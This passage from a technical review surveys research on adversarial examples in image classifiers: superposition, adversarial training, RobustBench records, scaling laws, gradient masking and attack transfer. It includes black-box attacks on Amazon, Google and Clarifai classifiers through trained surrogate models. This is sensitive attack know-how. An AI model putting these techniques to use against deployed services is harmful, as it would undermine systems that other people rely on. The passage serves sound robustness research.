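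A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's output as a combination of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. In the main comparison, the list was eight times as long as the layer was wide, and the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 directions for each output. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that a layer with more superposition stores more features and has more of them active at once, so the autoencoder should rebuild its output less accurately. Reconstruction error was consistently lower for the more robust classifiers.

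Gorton and Lewis write that they can think of no other change that would lower the error, but adversarial training could also lower it by making a layer's outputs vary along fewer directions. An autoencoder would then rebuild them more easily whether or not the features overlap. It is also unclear which network they used. They call it ResNet18, but the widths they give for its four stages, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, are those of ResNet-50. The last stage of ResNet-18 has a width of only 512, so either the name or the list of widths must be wrong. The trend across training budgets may survive the correction, but the result cannot be assigned to a particular architecture until someone establishes which is wrong.

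If attacks work through interference, they should activate many autoencoder features at once. In the last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, images altered by the one-step attack 128, and images altered by PGD 351. The PGD figure fits the hypothesis, but it could also mean that an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more features to describe an unusual input.

A different measure gives a less tidy picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but look at how evenly it uses its directions. If $p_i$ is the share of total activation that belongs to direction $i$, the effective number of features is

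$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective number of features $F = 4$. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which correlated with the known answer at 0.94 in toy networks. Further experiments applied the measure to several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced $F$ when the task was hard or the network was small. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training increased $F$ and improved robustness.

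Bereska and colleagues conclude that this result contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability. The result rules out the claim that robustness always requires fewer features, but it is less clear that overlap increased. $F$ also rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, and a layer with fewer effective features than neurons can add features without overlap.

### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

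If attacks exploit interference, the overlaps between features should determine which perturbation works best. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation for a small classifier. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence. The true label can therefore be recomputed after any attack, which is impossible with photographs. The network compresses the input $x$ to $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and scores class $c$ as $w_c^\top h$.

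A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of a target class $t$ relative to the source class $s$ by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta.$$

Under an L2 budget, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and $w_t - w_s$, even if the input belongs to neither class.

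Two of their examples, each with three classes in two dimensions, show why this matters. In both, class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and class 2 has $(0, 1)$. If class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, it overlaps equally with the other two, and the network's score for class 2 minus its score for class 1 is $x_2 - x_1$, exactly as it should be. An attacker who wants to turn class 1 into class 2 gains nothing by touching $x_3$. If class 3 has the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the difference becomes

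$$x_2 - x_1 - \sqrt2\,x_3.$$

Evidence for class 3 now counts in favour of class 1, so the attacker reduces it. With an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the best attack moves the network's comparison by $2\epsilon$ but the true comparison by only $\epsilon$. The network's answer can therefore change before the correct answer does, which makes an adversarial example possible.

Stevinson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the predicted perturbations and those that PGD found.

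| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity to PGD | Similarity to a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Adding a ReLU after the last layer left the two larger results unchanged. The match is somewhat expected, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, and PGD also follows a gradient. The formula would hold even without superposition, but the best attack would then change only the evidence for the two classes involved.

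Removing the overlap is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tried. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. With five dimensions and a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was 87.2% for 10 classes and 33.5% for 20. Adding classes may also make the task harder in other ways, because the gaps between the leading class and its rivals shrink. Another experiment kept one class perpendicular to the rest during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

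### Why attacks might transfer

The same formula suggests when two networks should be vulnerable to the same perturbation. Rotating all the internal directions of a network by a matrix $Q$ leaves the best attack unchanged, because

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

Two networks can therefore represent the same image with quite different numbers and still have the same weak directions, as long as the angles between their features match.

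Stevinson and colleagues propose that the training data determine those angles. Features that are often active together cause the most interference if they overlap, so training tends to separate them. To test this, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights on each of three kinds of data and compared all 45 pairs. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. In the third kind of data, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together. Nearly all the networks trained on it learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

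This offers an explanation for transfer, which the dimpled manifold account lacks. It could also explain how Nakkiran built perturbations that fool only one network, if they exploit overlaps specific to that network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks in the wrong-label experiment can learn from adversarial perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A new network could decode these combinations only if it arranged its features in much the same way, so their suggestion depends on the data determining that arrangement.

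The rise from 5% to 98% comes entirely from toy networks, though. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different starting weights also develop similar overlaps between classes, such as "cat" being closer to "dog". But when the classifiers were trained from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time. If overlaps in the last layer were the main reason attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between these pretrained classifiers.

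### Tests on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next looked for the same effects in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final one and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the score of every class other than the source and the target, and correlated these changes with the pattern predicted from the overlaps. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

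The results below are for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The attack had a max-norm budget of 2/255. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of runs.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
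| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap clearly shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow. This is partly a result of algebra, because the network computes all ten scores from the numbers in that layer. If the layer has only two numbers, a change that favours "car" over "truck" has to shift the other eight scores in a largely fixed pattern.

The last column matters more for the cause of adversarial examples. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 reduced the average overlap by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues use this comparison to reject the explanation that narrow layers are fragile simply because they reduce the network's capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with accuracy on clean ones, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. But the same figures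 are also evidence against overlap between classes being the main source of fragility in these networks, since removing most of it should then have helped more. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, might still be responsible.

A network can also develop overlap without a narrow layer. In a 384-dimensional layer, 29 directions accounted for 95% of the variation. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps weights small, reduced that number to 6, and the correlation with the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

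Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in some networks that may not be superposition. Earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this conclusion. They trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens, and small perturbations fool it nearly every time even though it has no hidden layer in which to store features. Gorton and Lewis think that superposition may be the primary cause, and that in principle it can explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. The toy experiments establish that superposition can cause fragility, but no experiment has yet measured how much of a real classifier's fragility it accounts for.

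### Whether less superposition is only a side effect

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes an answer that combines superposition with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. In this account, adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less overlap between them.

Elimadi used the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but decided in advance which features would be non-robust. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 robust features by 6 and those of 70 non-robust features by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

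The design makes this outcome very likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, which depends mostly on the large features. At the highest sparsity, where each feature is active one time in ten, the budget is about 0.9. A non-robust feature's value never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or reverse several at once, and the network loses little by ignoring them. The toy networks also rebuild their input instead of predicting a label, so "non-robust" here means small, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it for features that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse. Elimadi acknowledges that the construction is an approximation, and tested only sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training did.

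If the explanation is right, it weakens part of the case for superposition. Adversarial training would make a network robust by removing fragile features, and superposition would fall because the network had fewer features to store. The lower autoencoder error in robust ImageNet classifiers would then not be evidence that interference had made the ordinary classifier fragile. To separate the two explanations in a real network, an experimenter would have to reduce the overlap between features while keeping the features and layer width the same.

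### How much of image space each class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than individual features. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For most of their classifiers, they define it as every possible image for which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise that probability until it passes the threshold, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

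They then measure how many directions the samples spread across. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their $D$ main directions, the participation ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 10 for ten directions with equal variance, but 3.6 if one of the ten has nine times the variance of each of the others. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives lower bounds. This second measure was at least 500 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs of one class. The participation ratios differ even more.

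| Network | Values per image | Images the network assigns to a class | Photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, which does not output class probabilities in the same way, the criterion was a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and a caption. Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". The samples still looked like noise, and their dimension was the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. The problem therefore extends beyond networks trained on a fixed list of classes.

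Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a class that spreads in almost every direction fills so much of image space that every image, whatever it shows, lies close to it. They illustrate this with ellipsoids placed at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all of them. Their argument depends on a property of the network that training can change, whereas arguments from concentration of measure start from the dimension of the data or of the space around it.

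They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. The ratio was closer to that of photographs in a few cases, such as a network with 71% robust accuracy that had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. Its samples for those classes were recognisable pictures. But the relationship between robustness and dimension is loose, since a network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

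The measurements are hard to interpret, partly because each sample starts as noise. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident that the noise is a cat, the resulting sample is still almost pure noise. A million images of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as the value for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Salvatore and colleagues report, as a second confirmed prediction, that the distance from noise to a class region shrinks as the region's dimension grows. But short distances by themselves produce high participation ratios, so the two findings are not independent.

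The comparison with people has a similar weakness. It compares every image the network accepts only with photographs, although people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or under faint noise. The ellipsoid model also does not match the size of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows only 1.74.

None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension of its class regions, so the correlation does not establish that lower dimension makes a network robust. It may, or adversarial training may produce both lower dimension and robustness. For instance, adversarial training may make a network respond to larger and smoother patterns, so that noise has to change a lot before it resembles a cat. An experiment that lowered the dimension directly, without adversarial training, could distinguish these possibilities.

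## What training against attacks has achieved

Adversarial training is the most widely studied attempt to remove adversarial examples, and nearly all of the most robust image classifiers use it. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image within the budget. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average of these worst cases low. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training algorithm approximates it. For each batch of images, it does the following:

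1. It attacks each image with several steps of PGD.
2. It then keeps the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
3. It moves to the next batch and attacks again, because the updated network has different weaknesses.

Many later methods use a loss called TRADES, which separates accuracy from stability:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

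Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the second term.

Generating attacks during training takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this compute in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one for the output and two for the gradients. A PGD step takes two, because it computes the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so ten PGD steps take 20. TRADES adds one before the attack and about six for the final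 update, for a total of about 27, or nine times as many as an ordinary step.

### How far robust accuracy has risen

RobustBench is a public benchmark that tests published defences with AutoAttack and lowers a defence's recorded accuracy if another attack reduces it further. The table shows selected results on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The first row comes from an older copy of the leaderboard (RobustBench, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), and the rest come from the list in *robustbench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

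| Main change | Year | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method of Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES loss | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network with extra data | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Synthetic images from better generative models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| New network design (Peng and colleagues) | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
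| Better balance of network size and data (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 27 points in the first six years and by less than three in the next. The record still seems to be 73.71%. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, in its entry *robustbench*, dates the last change to RobustBench's files to March 2025. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 98 RobustBench models for the same test, and none was newer than 2024. Bunzel does give 75.28% for a network that Croce and colleagues list at 73.10%, probably because Bunzel reports accuracy under AutoAttack alone, while RobustBench lists the lowest figure from any known attack.

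On ImageNet, the benchmark uses half the budget, 4/255. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has 76.52% accuracy on unaltered images and zero under attack. ResNet-50s trained against attacks reached a robust accuracy of 29.22% in 2019 and 34.96% in 2020. The best entry, Swin-L, a large vision transformer from late 2023, has a robust accuracy of 59.68% and scores 78.62% on unaltered images. A large modern convolutional network reaches 58.48% under attack, so the gain does not depend on the transformer architecture.

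### The loss of ordinary accuracy

These tables do not show how accurate each network would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel estimated this for 186 robust models by looking up published accuracies for ordinary networks. Ordinary networks with exactly the same architecture were available for 90 of the models.

| Test images and budget | Exact matches | Average change in accuracy on unaltered images |
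|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

The loss in accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. This fits the theory that networks tell similar classes apart partly by fragile patterns. But the networks compared differed in more than adversarial training. The ordinary ones came from other projects that used other training methods, and some of the robust ones had extra training data, which may hide part of the loss.

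More data and computation can recover much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. The record network is only about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images than RobustBench's ordinary network, which scores 94.78%. But the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5%.

### What scaling laws predict

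Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much further computation could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight networks of one family, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Generative models that imitate CIFAR-10 produced the images at seven levels of quality. The researchers then fitted this curve to the networks' loss under attack:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

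$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs on the best synthetic images. They estimated the effect of quality from three other sets, and the curve then accurately predicted results on two sets they had held back. Two other fitting methods led to similar conclusions.

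The curve showed that the previous leading method's network was too large for the computation it used. With about the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network of 267 million. A larger run on 500 million image samples then set the record of 73.71%.

Further gains appear to need far more computation. Training the record network took a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. That would occupy 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for roughly 3,000 years. With unlimited computation as well, they project that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%.

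The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs extrapolates to four billion times the compute of the largest run in the fit, which used about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs by the paper's formula. It also assumes the same kind of network and the same training method. The result is good evidence that scaling up this method will not solve the problem soon, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

A smaller study by Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the use of synthetic images, among other things. They sorted the runs by training cost into 19 groups and fitted a curve to the best result in each:

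$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent this small, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. On this curve, going from 73.71% to 90% would take about 500 million times as much computation. That is close to the billionfold increase implied by Bartoldson and colleagues, but the agreement means little. An exponent of 0.015, which would also round to about 0.01 or 0.02, would require only about 600,000 times as much. The curve also has no ceiling, so it cannot be right at the upper end. In addition, the two studies share an author and use the same family of networks.

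Debenedetti and colleagues also used their runs to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. Synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters mattered most. The choice of loss made a large difference without synthetic images, but adding them reduced its effect and increased that of network size. Much of the rise in robust accuracy since 2017 therefore came from better data and methods, which a curve based on computation alone cannot predict.

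Newer work has not overturned the estimate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much more hopeful trend, in which each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 points. But that figure is an average over random perturbations, masks and natural corruptions such as blur. None of these is found by searching for the worst perturbation within a budget, so the result is weak evidence of robust accuracy against an attacker who searches for one.

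### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The predicted plateau near 90% might reflect a flaw in the curve or in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. If they would have got the other 7,371 images right, the people would average 90.46% on the whole attacked set, very close to the plateau, and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

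The three people also classified the original images, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to recognise even before an attack. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower on average, so the attack caused much of the difficulty.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like that class. The rest showed no clear object.

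These images are not adversarial examples as defined at the start, because their true label has changed or disappeared. They make up about 7% of the test set. The often-quoted figure of 10% is the average human error rate. Excluding these images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Invalid images account for just over a quarter of the network's failures. The other 1,902 failures are real errors on images that people can still recognise.

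The study had few judges, and they knew its purpose, so the exact share is uncertain. The share also depends on the network under attack. An ordinary network can be fooled by changes that look like noise and don't alter what the picture shows, but to fool a robust network, the attacker often has to draw part of another object. As networks become more robust, a benchmark that assumes attacks never change the correct label will become less accurate.

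### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can defeat them by making that gradient useless, even if adversarial examples remain just as close to the original images.

A network can look robust to an attack without being harder to fool. Suppose it gives the correct class a score of 12 and the runner-up a score of 7. Multiplying all its scores by 1,000 doesn't change the label it gives any image, so every adversarial example still works. But the gap between the two scores grows to 5,000, and the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient become zero, so PGD, which uses the gradient to choose each step, fails. An attacker who divides the scores by 1,000 finds the same adversarial examples as before.

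Randomness can have a similar effect, because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. So can a defence that runs its own search before answering, because the attacker cannot easily trace the gradient through the search. Croce and colleagues exclude defences from RobustBench if they have gradients that are generally zero, random outputs or an internal optimisation loop. They explain that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

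AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that does not use gradients, to reduce the risk that a defence looks strong only because it was tested with a weak attack. The older RobustBench leaderboard includes several published defences that almost completely failed this test. One from a leading conference in 2019 had 89.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.28% under attack, and another from 2020 had 93.79% and 0.26%. Stronger attacks also lower the scores of genuine defences. In a demonstration on 50 images, an adversarially trained network scored 58% under ordinary PGD and 52% after two stronger versions.

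A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined predictions from several layers of a network, computed from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The defence withstood standard attacks, and attempts to fool it produced changes that resembled the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of human-like features. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) independently re-evaluated the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had hidden the gradient. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to below 15%, which shows that changes that make sense to people don't prove a network is robust.

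### Experiments on people

Several arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable would also apply to human vision, so researchers have tested whether people are vulnerable. In *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool convolutional networks and showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but were generally unaffected when they had enough time to look.

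Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people more time and used a more sensitive test. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. They picked the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two of the 256 brightness levels. The bias was slight, and participants did not mistake the picture for a cat, whereas a change of that size can make an ordinary network confidently do so.

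Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs changed what people saw. People were easier to fool when the network used to build the attack had been adversarially trained. Such networks apparently rely on more of the patterns that people use.

The meaning of "fooled" differs between these experiments. People's considered judgment defines the true label of a photograph. Someone who misidentifies the object after a brief glimpse but corrects the answer later has made a mistake. If most people still see a different object after looking carefully, the label has changed, and a network that agrees with them isn't wrong.

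These results don't settle whether adversarial examples are inevitable. The experiments show that human vision responds weakly to some of the same perturbations as networks, so it is not perfectly robust. But all the attacks were built on networks, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. An attack that used that gradient might lower people's accuracy much further, so the 90.46% they achieved doesn't measure human robust accuracy. On the available evidence, though, people resist perturbations that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so most of that network's vulnerability is probably avoidable, even if some is not.

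### Which obstacles more training could remove

The amount of computation required is the easiest obstacle to address. The ninefold increase comes mainly from running ten attack steps for every update, and a faster way to find useful perturbations would reduce it. By using computation more efficiently, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less of it, but savings of this size hardly affect the large gap to human performance.

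The loss of accuracy may also be partly avoidable. Combining the answers of a robust network and an ordinary one reduces the trade-off between robustness and accuracy but doesn't remove it. MixedNUTS, a RobustBench entry that does this, has 95.19% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack. Compared with the entry that holds the record for robust accuracy, it is about one and a half points more accurate on unaltered images and four points less accurate under attack.

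A narrow threat model (the set of changes that training prepares for) is harder to overcome with scale. Adversarial training can make a network less robust to changes outside the budget, as Yin and colleagues found with artificial fog. Croce and colleagues report the same effect in three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, although they note that adversarial training helps against common corruptions on average. A high score at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to changes outside that budget, including ones that people would barely notice.

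The deepest difficulty with adversarial training is that it uses a fixed perturbation budget as a stand-in for human judgment. The budget is too strict in some cases, such as a mild fog that leaves the object obvious, and too generous in others, where it allows changes that turn one animal into another. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks made during training also produce invalid images, which no longer match their original labels. If so, adversarial training teaches the network to mislabel them. They propose that people identify invalid images and remove them from the benchmark. This is feasible for a test set of 10,000 images but impractical for training, since their record network trained on 500 million samples, each with a new attack.

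## Tests of transfer between image classifiers

Transfer between models shows which weaknesses they have in common. If a perturbation exploited a fault found in only one network, it would damage another network's performance no more than random noise of the same size. When it does much more damage than noise, the two networks must share something that makes them fragile in similar directions.

### How researchers measure transfer

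The experimenter uses a surrogate model's weights to build adversarial images, runs the same images through a target model, and counts the target's errors. Random noise of the same size, added to the original images, provides a baseline. In the MNIST test of Szegedy and colleagues, noise could account for about two-fifths of the apparent transfer of the smaller perturbations.

An untargeted attack transfers if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack transfers only if the target model gives the label the attacker chose. The measured transfer rate also depends on which images are counted, because an error on an image that the target model already misclassified is not evidence of transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts only images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that the surrogate,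 the model used to create the attack, misclassifies afterwards. Including attacks that failed on the surrogate would usually lower the rate.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether attacks transfer between models that work in different ways. They used neural networks, logistic regression (a linear classifier), support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples), decision trees (which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values) and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

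One study split the 50,000 MNIST training digits into five separate sets and trained one model of each kind on each set, so no two models of the same kind shared a training digit. With a max-norm budget of 0.3, over 94% of attacks still transferred between logistic regression models and at least 49% between neural networks.

They then trained one model of each kind on all the digits. Depending on which model the attack was built on, the decision tree misclassified 47% to 89% of attacked digits, and the neural network 0.8% to 38%. Attacks built on logistic regression fooled the decision tree 87% of the time, even though a decision tree has no gradient to follow. The lowest rates are hard to interpret, because attacks built on the decision tree changed the digits by only about a tenth as much as the others.

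Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They queried each service 800 times and trained a logistic regression surrogate on its outputs. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the attacked images, and Google's misclassified 89%. These results are weaker evidence of a shared natural weakness, because each surrogate had been trained to imitate its target.

### The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks

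In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For the targeted attacks, they chose labels very different in meaning from the true ones.

They also built attacks on an ensemble of four surrogates at once and tested them on the fifth network. For a target label $t$, the targeted version minimises

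$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\,p_i(t \mid x')\Big),$$

where $p_i(t \mid x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to $t$ for the altered image $x'$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on a network that had played no part in building them.

| Target network | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
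|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Untargeted attacks transferred easily, but targeted attacks built on a single surrogate model almost never did. Targeted attacks built on four surrogates could transfer, and did so most often when the attacked model was a ResNet. In those cases, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, so the similar designs probably helped.

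The perturbations were large. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 23 of the 256 brightness levels for attacks built on one surrogate, 17 for untargeted attacks built on the ensemble and 30 for targeted ones. Perturbations below 2 levels fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. Increasing the distortion did not help targeted attacks built on one surrogate, so the larger perturbations do not explain why targeted attacks built on the ensemble succeeded.

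To investigate the gap, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that each network gave to nearby images on a two-dimensional plane. One axis followed the gradient of VGG-16 and the other was a random direction. The region with the correct label had a similar outline in all five networks, so a change that moved the image out of this region in one network usually did so in the others. Further away, the labels differed even between the three ResNets. Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane.

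An untargeted attack therefore only has to cross a boundary that the networks roughly share, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular region that may lie elsewhere in another network. An ensemble helps because it directs the search to places where several networks agree. The map illustrates this explanation for only one photograph, so it does not establish how general the explanation is.

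The attacks also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose design, training data and list of labels were unknown to the experimenters. Of the targeted images built using four surrogate models, 76% received labels unrelated to their content and 18% received labels close to the attacker's target. For images built using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether labels matched, so these numbers are approximate.

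### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation must work on images that the attacker has not seen. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one by working through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the perturbation failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest further change that would do so, then brought the result back within the size limit if necessary. They repeated this until the perturbation changed the labels of enough photographs.

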